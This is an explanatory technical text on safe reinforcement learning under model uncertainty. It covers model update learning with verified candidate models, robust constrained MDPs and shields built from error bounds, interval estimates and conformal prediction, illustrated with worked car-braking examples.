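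Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round tends to zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In n dimensions, the regret from learning inside the region grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this part's average per round takes 8 times as many rounds in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. The rest of the regret comes from abstaining on distant inputs and can dominate when such inputs are common.

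In simulations with one-dimensional inputs, a standard algorithm that ignores distance when it explores did well when extreme inputs were rare. It performed terribly when they were common and caused large losses, while the cautious algorithm learned which inputs to commit on.

The result is useful because it needs no human adviser and no limit on the worst loss. It also doesn't need a known safety margin, unlike the method of mixing experiments with a strictly safe policy. But the agent makes mistakes inside the trusted region, so the guarantee covers regret and does not rule out harm. The designer also has to know L and the noise level.

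The assumption that a harmless fallback exists limits the result most. An assistant that declines a question usually leaves the situation much as it was, so declining does little harm. But a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves the patient with an unfinished operation, and a car that does nothing at 20 m/s keeps moving towards any obstacle ahead. The car's fallback has to be braking, which can itself cause harm if a lorry is too close behind.

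## Keeping several candidate models and ruling them out

A single model that assumes 4 m/s² of braking protects a car with weak brakes, but makes a car with better brakes always keep an unnecessarily long gap. Fulton and Platzer proposed a learner that begins cautiously and relaxes as evidence comes in. It starts with several verified models, treats each as possibly true and discards those that its observations contradict. They call this algorithm *model update learning* and the general problem *verifiably safe off-model learning*, which means learning with a formal safety guarantee when no single accurate model is known at design time.

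### How model update learning works

Each candidate model comes with a finished safety proof, a controller monitor and a model monitor. At every step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It checks the last transition against each candidate's model monitor and discards the candidates that do not allow it. (On the first step there is nothing to check.)
2. It lists the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept.
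3. The learner picks one of these actions in its usual way.
4. The environment responds, and the learner updates its estimates from the new state and the reward.

The loop works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the list of available actions. Justified speculative control, which has a single model, lifts every restriction once an observation contradicts that model. Model update learning lifts only the restrictions that came from the discarded candidate.

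Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 55 m, and its designers consider braking values of 4, 5 and 6 m/s² possible. The table shows what each candidate requires and predicts. The last column gives the gap the car would need before accelerating if, after half a second of braking, only that candidate were left.

| Braking value | Gap needed to accelerate now | Speed after 0.5 s of braking | Gap after 0.5 s of braking | Gap then needed to accelerate |
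|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 47.0 m | 17.0 m/s | 45.75 m | 35.75 m |
| 5 m/s² | 54.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 45.6 m | 43.2 m |
| 4 m/s² | 65.4 m | 18.0 m/s | 45.5 m | 54.4 m |

With a gap of 55 m, the car could safely accelerate under two of the candidates but not under the 4 m/s² candidate, and the algorithm allows an action only if it is safe under all of them. Full braking is safe under all three, since even the weakest brakes stop the car in 50 m. The car therefore brakes, and its speed half a second later shows which candidate is right. If the speed is 17 m/s, the algorithm discards the 4 and 5 m/s² candidates, and the car may accelerate because its gap of 45.75 m exceeds the required 35.75 m. If the algorithm had kept the 4 m/s² candidate, the car would need 49.25 m at that speed and would have to keep braking. If the speed is 18 m/s, only the 4 m/s² candidate remains, so the car keeps braking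 and stops with 5 m to spare.

Some actions, such as accelerating, don't help rule out candidates because they don't test the brakes. At a gap of 70 m, all three candidates permit acceleration. After half a second, the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 59.75 m left. Under the 4 m/s² candidate, accelerating again would require a gap of 71.25 m, so the car has to brake. This tests the brakes while there is still room to stop.

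Real speed sensors are not exact, so the monitors have to allow for measurement error. If a reading can be off by 0.3 m/s, a reading of 17.25 m/s fits both 5 and 6 m/s², and the algorithm has to keep both candidates until a later observation separates them.

### Changing a model and its proof together

Every candidate needs a safety proof, and writing each one by hand is laborious, so Fulton and Platzer automate part of the work. A *verification-preserving model update* takes a model and the script of its safety proof, and returns a changed model and a script that proves the changed model safe. A model's differential equations are an assumption about the world, while its control rule follows from the equations and the safety property. An update can therefore change the equations, then derive a new control rule and a new proof from them.

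The simplest update fills in a parameter. In the car's general model, the braking value is a symbol, B. The three-instruction proof script assumes the initial condition, uses the stopping-distance condition gap > v²/(2B) as the invariant, and leaves the remaining steps to the automatic prover. The update replaces B with a number throughout the model and the script. With B = 4, the invariant becomes gap > v²/8, and the control rule changes to match. The new script still works because the original argument holds for every positive B. Applying the update with B = 4, 5 and 6 produces the three candidates in the table.

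Another update turns an obstacle at a fixed point (x, y) into a moving one. It adds the equations x′ = −y and y′ = x, which make the obstacle circle the origin, and changes the controller so that the robot keeps clear of the whole circle instead of a single point. The proof must now also show that the obstacle stays on its circle. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2xx′ + 2yy′ = −2xy + 2xy = 0, so it stays constant. A robot that can't tell whether an object is stationary or circling can keep both models as candidates until it has watched the object for a while.

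Fulton and Platzer suggest applying all available updates to all available models, up to some fixed number of rounds. The designers then don't have to write down the accurate model, as long as some chain of updates leads to it. But the number of candidates grows quickly. Five updates that each produce one new model can turn a single model into 156 within three rounds, counting the original, and each of them can block actions. An update also preserves the proof without giving any reason to believe that the new equations describe the world.

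### The safety theorem

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if one of the initial candidates is accurate and at least one action is always safe under all remaining candidates. The run must also begin in a state that satisfies the accurate model's initial condition.

The proof uses the same induction as for a single model, but also shows that the accurate model remains among the candidates. It is among them at the start. At each later step, the learner's action has passed the controller monitors of all remaining candidates, including the accurate model's, so the new state is safe for the same reason as in the single-model case. The new transition also passes the accurate model's monitor, so the algorithm keeps that model for the next step.

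The learner does not need to identify the accurate candidate to stay safe. The other candidates, even if completely wrong, can only reduce the set of allowed actions.

As before, the model monitor must not raise false alarms. Here, a single false alarm would permanently remove the accurate model, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Experiments that shrink the set

The learner can stay safe without identifying the accurate model, but it often needs to identify that model to perform well. Fulton and Platzer therefore add another option to the usual choice between exploring and exploiting. With a probability called the elimination rate, the learner selects an action that will rule out at least one candidate. It finds such actions by comparing the candidates' predictions for each jointly safe action.

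Their convergence theorem states that the set shrinks to the accurate model alone with probability one, but it needs a strong extra condition. In every state, each wrong candidate must have an action that is safe under all candidates and leads to an observation that contradicts it. Suppose there are two wrong candidates and each step has a 20% chance of eliminating one. The probability that at least one survives 20 steps is

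0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ = 6.9%,

and it tends to zero as the run goes on. (The printed proof omits the factor 20, a binomial coefficient, but the limit is the same.)

Even the braking example does not quite meet the condition. When the car is standing still, braking has no effect, so no action distinguishes the candidates. The set may still shrink once the car moves again, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

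A learner that eliminates a candidate whenever it can may still fail to identify the true model, as a small counterexample in the paper shows. At time zero, the learner sets a quantity x to either 0 or 1 and cannot change it afterwards. In the three candidate models, x then grows at rate 0, at rate 5 or at a rate equal to x itself. Suppose the true rate is 0. Setting x to 0 rules out the rate of 5, but the other two candidates both predict that x will stay at 0 forever, so the learner can never tell them apart. Setting x to 1 would have separated all three.

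### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. An unknown factor p scaled the car's acceleration relative to the car in front, so the car could brake more or less than intended. The simulator drew a new p for each episode of at most 100 steps and kept it constant throughout. Fulton and Platzer created the candidate models with two updates. The first inserted p into the equations, with a matching controller and proof, and the second filled in specific values for p.

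Over 1,000 training episodes, model update learning had no safety violations, while the older method, justified speculative control, crashed 204 times, or about once every five episodes. Model update learning also collected substantially more reward.

The experiment had no violations, as the theorem predicts when the accurate model is among the candidates. It did not test what happens when the accurate model is missing. It also left out the most natural alternative, a single model that allows p to take any value in its range. Such a model would also have prevented the crashes, so the comparison with justified speculative control doesn't show how much reward the learner gains by eliminating candidates.

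The proofs also do not cover the program that ran. The simulation divided the continuous motion into discrete steps, though conservatively, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand. They say an existing verified compiler would remove both sources of error, but they did not use it for these tests.

### Where the method stops working

Suppose the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s², a value the designers did not include among the candidates. After half a second of braking from 20 m/s, the speed is 17.75 m/s. With exact monitors, this reading contradicts all three candidates, so the algorithm discards them. The rule that an action must be safe under every remaining candidate then forbids nothing, because no candidates remain. The car is free to accelerate, even though full braking would stop it in 35 m and it has 45.6 m left. In their earlier account, Fulton and Platzer propose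 turning to an unverified model at this point, as a last resort. For the car, it would be better to add one line of code that applies the brakes whenever the set of candidates is empty.

Designers could cover the values in between by giving each candidate a tolerance of ±0.5 m/s², so that the three together span 3.5 to 6.5 m/s². But a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs 57.1 m to stop from 20 m/s. With a gap of 55 m, the car might then be unable to stop in time under one of the candidates, so it would no longer have a safe start. Adding candidates makes the set more likely to contain an accurate one, but it reduces the number of situations in which the system can begin.

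The remaining candidates may also have no safe action in common. Suppose a car is too close to stop for a pedestrian, who is about to step left according to one model and right according to another. Steering either way is safe only if the pedestrian steps the other way, so no action is safe under both models. The algorithm does not look ahead to avoid such situations. Instead, the definition of a model update learning process requires that a jointly safe action exist in every state. Designers would have to prove this for the whole set of models, in addition to the safety proof for each one.

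Discarded candidates never return, even if conditions change. If the car has established that its brakes deliver 6 m/s² and a brake line then starts to leak, the car no longer allows for the possibility of 4 m/s². Resetting the set helps only if the current state is safe under every restored candidate. At 17 m/s, a car that assumes 6 m/s² is allowed to get as close as 24.1 m to the obstacle, but stopping at 4 m/s² takes 36.1 m, so a reset at a gap of 30 m would come too late.

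In a second simulation by Fulton and Platzer, a car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then has to avoid a pedestrian who may or may not enter a crosswalk. The algorithm resets between the two tasks, restoring the full set of candidate models. This is safe because the designers ensure that every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second. But a brake line can start leaking at any time, including when a reset would not be safe.

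A single model in which braking can take any value from 4 to 6 m/s² at each step would protect a car whose brakes vary within that range. But at 17 m/s the car would always need 49.25 m of clear road to accelerate, even after a hundred stops at 6 m/s². The candidate set reduces this to 35.75 m by assuming that the braking value is unknown but constant.

### Meeting a cost budget in the worst case

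The same choice between one fixed unknown model and a freely varying one arises when the requirement is a cost budget. A *robust constrained Markov decision process* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* U and requires the policy to meet the budget under the worst member. Formally, the task is to find the policy π that maximises

min J_P(π) over all P in U, subject to max J_{c,P}(π) ≤ d over all P in U,

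where J_P is the expected return and J_{c,P} the expected cost under the transition probabilities P. The two worst cases are separate, so the model that gives the lowest return need not be the one that gives the highest cost.

In the earlier two-route example, the fast route earned 10, the slow one earned 6, and the budget allowed an average of 0.2 minutes per trip too close to other vehicles. Suppose a fast trip puts the car too close for 2 minutes in heavy traffic and never otherwise, and the designers know only that the probability of heavy traffic is between 50% and 100%. A fast trip then averages between 1 and 2 minutes too close. To stay within the budget in the worst case, the car may take the fast route on 10% of trips, which earns 6.4 on average. If the true probability is 50%, it could have taken the fast route on 20% of trips and earned 6.8. Unlike model update learning, the robust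 formulation cannot recover the difference, because its uncertainty set is fixed.

The shape of the set can make the policy even more cautious. Most algorithms assume *(s,a)-rectangularity*, which means that the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. Suppose exactly one of two bridges on a route is icy, nobody knows which, and crossing an icy bridge costs 1. Each of the two possible models gives a total cost of 1. A rectangular set that contains both models must also contain a model in which both bridges are icy, with a total cost of 2. If the budget is 1, the car may take the route under the original pair of models but not under the rectangular set.

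The rectangularity assumption is popular because it makes computation possible. *Dynamic programming* solves a decision problem by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), rectangularity is in a precise sense the minimal assumption under which this approach finds optimal policies when there is no separate constraint. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case analysis more generally as overly pessimistic, since it treats the environment as an opponent. It describes less conservative methods that optimise the expected result over a chosen quantile of the possible models, but a policy chosen that way may exceed its budget under the models left out.

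### Why Lagrangian methods can fail

With a single model, a Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with reward r − λc. This fails with several models because the return and the cost may have their worst cases in different models, and then no single model has the combined reward. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that standard robust dynamic programming does not find the best policy even for a fixed multiplier.

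Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, examined the main remaining option, *policy gradient* methods, which improve a policy in many small steps. They constructed a problem with only two models in which such a method gets stuck at a policy where one model is the worst case for the objective and the other is the worst case for the constraint. A small change towards the better action lowers the objective's cost under one model but raises the constraint's cost under the other by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the method leaves the policy unchanged, although switching completely to the better action would improve it. With a slight modification, the bad policy becomes a true local minimum that attracts nearby policies. For γ = 0.9, its penalised cost can be at least 1.69 above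 the best possible, on a scale where the objective's total cost is at most 10.

They also compared algorithms on randomly generated problems with five constraints. When the uncertainty set consisted of five random models, a Lagrangian method that averaged its past policies failed to find a feasible policy. When the set was a range of probabilities around one model, the same method without averaging failed. Their algorithm found a feasible policy with a low objective value in both cases. It sets a target for the objective, works at each step only on the requirement the policy violates most, and then adjusts the target.

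Strong duality can also fail, as a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the first state and must collect a minimum amount of credit, which it gets only in the second state. One action always keeps the agent in the first state. The other moves it to the second with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%, and from there it always returns to the first.

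With γ = 0.5 and a minimum credit of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a best ordinary policy that tries to move on 42% of its visits to the first state and earns 1.727 in the worst case. They give the dual problem a value of 1.755, which no ordinary policy can reach. The gap between the two values exists because a 75% chance of moving is the worst case for the reward, while a 25% chance is the worst case for the credit. If the chance of moving were a single known probability, the frequencies of different policies could be averaged as usual and there would be no gap. (The paper's own figures use a minimum credit of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.22.)

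*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) closes the gap by allowing more policies. The agent draws one deterministic policy at random before each run and follows it to the end. Strong duality then holds under Slater's condition. Here the mixture's value is the average of each policy's own worst case, so the mixture meets the requirement only on average across runs. In the two-state example, the agent could always try to move in 45% of runs and never try in the other 55%. This meets the credit requirement on average and earns 1.755, but the agent collects no credit in 55% of runs.

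### A withdrawn guarantee and what replaced it

The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues also claimed that their algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem. That claim was wrong, and the current version opens with an erratum. The proof wrongly assumed that a minimum over a set of options stays the same when averages of those options are also allowed. As a counterexample, suppose one player picks y to make the product xy small, and another then picks x between −1 and 1 to make it large. The result is 1 if y must be −1 or 1, but 0 if y can also be their average, 0. The erratum does not withdraw the finding that Lagrangian methods can get stuck.

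*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions, two models and no separate constraint. A gradient method that starts with the policy "always take the second action" stays near it, at a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for "always take the first action". This happens when different models are tied for the worst case and small policy changes that lower the cost under one raise it under another.

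A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the difficulty in general, because finding a nearly optimal policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard, even though any given policy is easy to evaluate. For γ = 0.9, this holds even if "nearly optimal" allows an error of 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. With cost constraints, even deciding whether any policy meets all the budgets is NP-hard, and this remains true under rectangularity. These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be easier.

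A "never" requirement avoids this particular obstacle, even with several candidate models. After the proofs are done, which is the hard part, model update learning only has to check each action against each candidate's monitor, so checking 100 candidates takes about 100 times as long as checking one.

Problems with budgets remain tractable when the transition probabilities are known and only the costs are uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient methods find nearly optimal policies in this case. Designers can also use the linear programme for ordinary constrained problems, adding one budget constraint for each candidate cost function. The gradient result also covers rectangular sets when there is a single objective and no separate constraint.

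For uncertain transitions with constraints, Ma and colleagues offer an approximate method that doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. It estimates the worst-case value of the objective and of each constraint under the current policy. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the next update improves that constraint. If all constraints hold but the objective is below the best value recorded so far, the next update improves the objective. Otherwise, the algorithm records the policy and its value as the new best. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) also avoids multipliers, for problems with long-run average costs.

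Ma and colleagues trained agents in a 4-by-6 grid world with no slipping and limited the expected discounted cost of hitting obstacles or leaving the grid to 0.2. A method that treated the training environment as accurate learned the shortest path to the target, which risks breaking the limit when the floor is slippery. The robust method learned a longer, safer path.

Ma and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the violation of the constraints by two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. The second is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two models in the set, and more computation can't remove it. The first version of the paper omitted the second term, and they corrected the theorem after the public review discussion. The bound is therefore weakest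 when the designers know least about the environment, and they can reduce the second term only if they can justify a smaller set.

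## Updating the model while the system runs

Designers can justify a smaller uncertainty set if they have data about the environment, and some methods collect that data while the system runs. These methods estimate the environment model from observed transitions and recompute the safety filter as the estimate improves. The accurate model no longer has to be on a finite list of verified candidates, but the guarantee depends on how well past observations predict future ones.

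### A margin as large as the model's error

A shield can allow for errors in a learned model's predictions the same way it allows for errors in a camera's readings. If the true next state is always within ε of the predicted one, the shield can enlarge the unsafe region by ε on all sides and then rely on the predictions.

When a shield looks several steps ahead, the errors add up. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig handle this with a shield called SPICE in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022). The *weakest precondition* of a requirement is the least restrictive condition on the current state that guarantees the requirement will hold afterwards. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be above 0, the weakest precondition is x > −1.

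In their example, a car must keep its speed v at or below 1. The model is v′ = v + 0.1a + e, where a is the acceleration and the error e lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The car's speed is 0.9 and the shield looks two steps ahead. With the worst possible errors, the two accelerations must satisfy

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1.

This means a₀ is at most 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ is at most 0.8. If the learner proposes a₀ = 1, the shield picks the closest value for which some a₁ satisfies both conditions. The paper gives 0.8, which is right if the car can't brake. If the car can brake with a₁ = −0.1, the answer is 0.9.

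SPICE begins with a random policy and no shield, because it has no model yet. It fits a model to the first transitions, then alternates between collecting data under the shield and refitting the model. If the probability that the prediction error exceeds ε is below δ at each step, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, for any i within the shield's lookahead. With δ = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99.5% after five steps. The error bound has to hold wherever the shield uses the model, including in states where the learner has little data. The shield also needs at least one plan that meets the conditions, and a car without brakes at a speed of 0.995 has none.

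In ten simulated tasks, constrained policy optimisation had on average 9.5 times as many violations during training as SPICE, and a method that trained a neural network to predict long-term safety had 3.8 times as many. The results varied widely between tasks. In one task SPICE had 6 violations and both other methods had over 2,300, but in a car-racing task SPICE had 1,169 and the neural method had 1,047. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE did worse in some tasks because it uses a linear approximation of its model, which can be inaccurate, and because it looks only a few steps ahead.

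### Shields built from interval estimates

SPICE assumes a bound on the model's error. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the uncertainty from the amount of data. They assume the designer knows all the states and which transitions are possible, but not how probable each transition is. On the icy grid, for example, the designer knows which cells are icy but not how often the robot slides.

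The method counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. If an outcome makes up a share p̂ of n independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives the two-sided interval

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

which contains the true probability with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 4 failures in 200 trials give 2% ± 9.6 percentage points, so the upper bound is 11.6%. With 400 failures in 20,000 trials, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound falls to 3.0%.

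The shield relies on every interval being right at once, so the method divides δ among all the uncertain transitions. With 3,200 of them and a total δ of 10%, the upper bound after 4 failures in 200 trials rises to 18.6%. Brorholt and colleagues therefore default to a less demanding estimator, *linearly updating intervals*, which starts from a prior interval and moves both ends towards the observed rate. If the prior interval runs from almost 0 to 1 and counts as 10 observations, 4 failures in 200 trials give a lower end of 4/210 = 1.9% and an upper end of 14/210 = 6.7%. This interval is much narrower, but it has no guarantee for finite data. Both estimators converge to the true probabilities if the learner tries every transition infinitely often.

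From these intervals, a program computes each action's probability of staying safe for the next h steps, assuming the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and the best possible later actions. This robust shield permits an action if that probability is at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability of safety is within κ of the highest. In the experiments, h was 100, θ was 5% and κ was 1%. An optimistic version assumes the most favourable probabilities. If an action's risk could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it.

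The method recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. A robust shield treats an action the learner has hardly tried much like one known to be risky, so it can stop the learner from collecting the data that would relax the shield. To avoid this, the learner ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks at random from all actions. An episode of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one such step, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training.

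The shield's remaining guarantee is that, if the environment is static and the Hoeffding intervals are all correct, every action that passes the θ test has some continuation with a true risk of at most θ over the next h steps. The test at each step does not count the risk the agent has already taken, so θ does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Each recomputation is also another chance for an interval to miss the true value, so a guarantee for all of training would need a smaller δ per update.

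Brorholt and colleagues ran the method 100 times in each of five simulated environments. The table shows the average results for the final policies with the default settings.

| Environment | Main danger | Reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
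| Sinkholes | slipping into holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | a rewarding but risky road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | drifting into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the final policy earned more reward in the last two environments (9.57 and 30.35), but 40.1% and 99.2% of its episodes there were unsafe. In the aircraft environment, the shielded policy's risk was above the 5% threshold because the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. Routes the agent had flown frequently had narrow intervals, so they looked safer than better routes it had rarely tried, and the shield kept the agent on the familiar ones.

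In the gravity environment, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the probability of an unsafe episode from 47.1% to 1.5%, but reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. At the crossroads, where each road takes 100 steps, the agent took the risky road with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer and the safe one with 100 or more. Updating the shield more often did not always improve safety. In the aircraft environment, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe with an update every 250 episodes, and 7.0% with an update every 2,000.

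### Inferring hidden parameters from recent transitions

A robot may face different friction, mass or gravity each time it starts, so counts from earlier episodes may not apply. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, treat these quantities as hidden parameters that are constant within an episode but vary between episodes. Their shield infers the current dynamics from recent transitions using a *function encoder*, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

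ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s,a) + … + b_k g_k(s,a).

The functions g are neural networks that the designers train in advance on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. While the robot runs, only the weights b change. The system fits them to the recent transitions with a quick least-squares calculation and gives them to the policy as an extra input.

In a simple invented example, suppose a car travelling at speed v loses b₁ + b₂v of its speed in half a second of full braking. If it loses 3.0 m/s from 20 m/s and 2.5 m/s from 10 m/s, the weights are b₁ = 2.0 and b₂ = 0.05. The model then predicts a loss of 2.8 m/s at 16 m/s. Two observations are enough because the designers have already fixed the form of the equation. If the real braking also depended on temperature, no choice of weights would be right at every temperature.

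The shield sets its safety margin by conformal prediction, which uses the size of past prediction errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and an accepted failure rate of δ = 2%, the margin Γ is the second-largest past error. If the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error exceeds Γ with probability at most 2/101, or just under 2%. This follows from the same ranking argument that is behind Jin and Egami's treatment rule.

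Whenever the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield works as follows:

1. It samples several actions from the policy.
2. It predicts the robot's and the obstacles' next positions for each action.
3. It accepts an action if the predicted distance to every obstacle exceeds the required distance by more than 2Γ, since both positions may be wrong by up to Γ.
4. It picks at random among the accepted actions with the largest distances. If it has accepted none, it takes the sampled action with the largest distance.

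A violation can happen only if the prediction error exceeds Γ or the shield has accepted no action. Suppose the first has a probability of at most δ at each step, and the second happens on a long-run share ε̄ of steps. The average cost rate, which here is the share of steps with a violation, is then at most

ε̄ + (1 − ε̄)δ = δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

With δ = 2%, the bound is 2% if an acceptable action is always available and 11.8% if none is available on a tenth of steps. Even the lower figure allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. The theorem allows ε̄ to be as high as 1, which makes the bound 100%, so the designers have to measure ε̄ or argue separately that it is small. They also need a cost structure like this one, in which safety depends on a quantity that the system can predict and that changes smoothly with the state.

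Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that successive states of a moving robot are not exchangeable, so they use adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting the margin to recent errors, and calibrate it separately in each episode. If the long-run share of misses stays at or below δ, a slightly weaker bound of δ + ε̄ still holds without exchangeability. The shield does not apply the conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, which are used only to collect calibration data. These steps don't affect an average over an endless run, but they make up a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

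Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two simulated robots and four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, combining it with a training method that penalises actions with a high expected cost. During training, they drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from between 0.3 and 1.7. The test outside this range used values between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and more obstacles. The combined method consistently came close to a high return with few violations. Constrained policy optimisation and another strict method also had few violations but had lower returns, and the other comparison methods varied widely. All the comparison methods received the true hidden parameters, which makes the result more impressive, though it covers only three trained policies per method. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

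Wider margins are a sensible response to poor predictions outside the training range. But they make it more likely that no action is acceptable, so safety may get worse even if the conformal bound holds.

### When the failure rate changes

Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 3.0% on the failure rate of the action that had failed 400 times in 20,000 trials. Suppose the shield permits this action while the bound is at most 5%, and the true failure rate then jumps from 2% to 10%. In the next 1,000 trials, the action fails 100 times.

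| Data used | Failures | Trials | Upper bound | True rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 trials | 4 | 200 | 11.6% | 2% |
| First 20,000 trials | 400 | 20,000 | 3.0% | 2% |
| All trials, after the jump | 500 | 21,000 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Only the 1,000 trials after the jump | 100 | 1,000 | 14.3% | 10% |

With all the data pooled, the upper bound is 3.3%, so the shield still permits an action that fails twice as often as the limit allows. At this failure rate, the bound passes the 5% limit only after about 7,500 trials and 750 failures. The interval wouldn't contain the true rate again until about 1.4 million trials after the jump. The calculation correctly bounds the average failure rate over all the trials, but the shield needs a bound on the current rate. Linearly updating intervals do no better here, since with the same prior as before, their upper end is 2.4% after the 1,000 new trials.

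Discarding old data would fix this but widen the intervals. If the system keeps only the latest 1,000 trials, its upper bound rises to 14.3% and the shield blocks the action. But before the jump, the same rule would have given a bound of 2% + 4.3% = 6.3%, so the shield would have blocked an action that was safe enough. A window of 5,000 trials is a reasonable compromise, with a bound of 3.9% before the jump that passes 5% after about 675 trials at the new rate. An action that the learner rarely tries may have very few results in any recent window. Once the shield blocks an action, the system collects no new results for it unless the system sometimes bypasses the shield.

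A change detector lets the system keep all its data until the failure rate seems to have changed. Suppose it checks each batch of 100 trials and deletes the history if a batch contains seven or more failures. At a failure rate of 10%, each batch has an 88% chance of triggering a deletion. At 2%, about one batch in 250 triggers a false alarm, after which the system needs roughly 2,050 new trials to bring its bound back to 5%. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, each batch has only a 3% chance of triggering the alarm.

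Both remedies respond only after failures occur. After the jump to 10%, a batch of 100 trials contains about ten failures, and the shield permits all of them before the detector responds. That many failures may be acceptable if a robot is dropping parcels, but not if a car is hitting pedestrians.

To bound the current rate in advance, the designer has to limit how fast it can change. If it changes by at most v per trial, the average rate over the last n trials can differ from the current rate by about vn/2. The margin above the observed rate is therefore

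√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + vn/2.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. For 95% confidence and a rate that can change by one percentage point per 1,000 trials, the best window is about 2,640 trials and the margin is 4.0 points. If the rate changes ten times more slowly, the best window is about 12,300 trials and the margin is 1.8 points. The smallest possible margin is proportional to the cube root of v, the speed of change, so halving the margin requires an eightfold reduction in v.

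### Guarantees for environments that keep changing

Few methods combine safety with continual learning, according to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026). Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, surveys these methods and sorts them by how they adapt:

- **Passive** methods keep the system in situations where its old data still apply, which fails if everything changes.
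- **Reactive** methods update after the change has shown up in the results.
- **Quick** methods infer the current context, as the function encoder does.
- **Proactive** methods also forecast the next change.

Most of the methods Tomashevskiy reviews assume that some relevant quantity changes smoothly, which in practice restricts them to slow changes. All but two offer only soft guarantees, which allow violations up to some limit. He says this is partly because hard constraints require the designer to know which states and actions will remain safe for the system's lifetime. One of the two exceptions, for instance, assumes that the designer knows the unsafe states of every new task in advance.

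Ding and Lavaei prove one of the soft guarantees in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022). The rewards, the transition probabilities and the constrained quantity can all change between episodes. The algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, as ordinary primal-dual methods do, and discards its old estimates at regular intervals. The designer has to know a *variation budget*, an upper limit on the total of all the changes from one episode to the next. The changes can be sudden as long as the total stays within it.

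The proof also needs one of two further conditions. Either the designer knows a separate variation budget for each period between restarts and some policy meets the constraint in every episode, or in every episode some policy meets the constraint with a known margin γ to spare. For finite problems under the second condition, the total violation over M episodes is at most proportional to

M^(2/3) × B^(1/3) / γ,

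where B is the sum of the variation budget and the total change in the best policy. (This leaves out logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.) The lost reward has a bound of the same form. Under the first condition, the bound on the violation grows at least as fast as M^(3/4).

If the total change B stays fixed as the number of episodes M grows, the average violation per episode tends to zero, but halving its bound takes eight times as many episodes. If the environment keeps changing at the same pace, B grows in proportion to M and the bound stops shrinking. It is then proportional to the cube root of B/M, the average change per episode, just as the margin for the failure rate was proportional to the cube root of v. In both cases, old data reduce the random error but describe the environment as it was before it changed.

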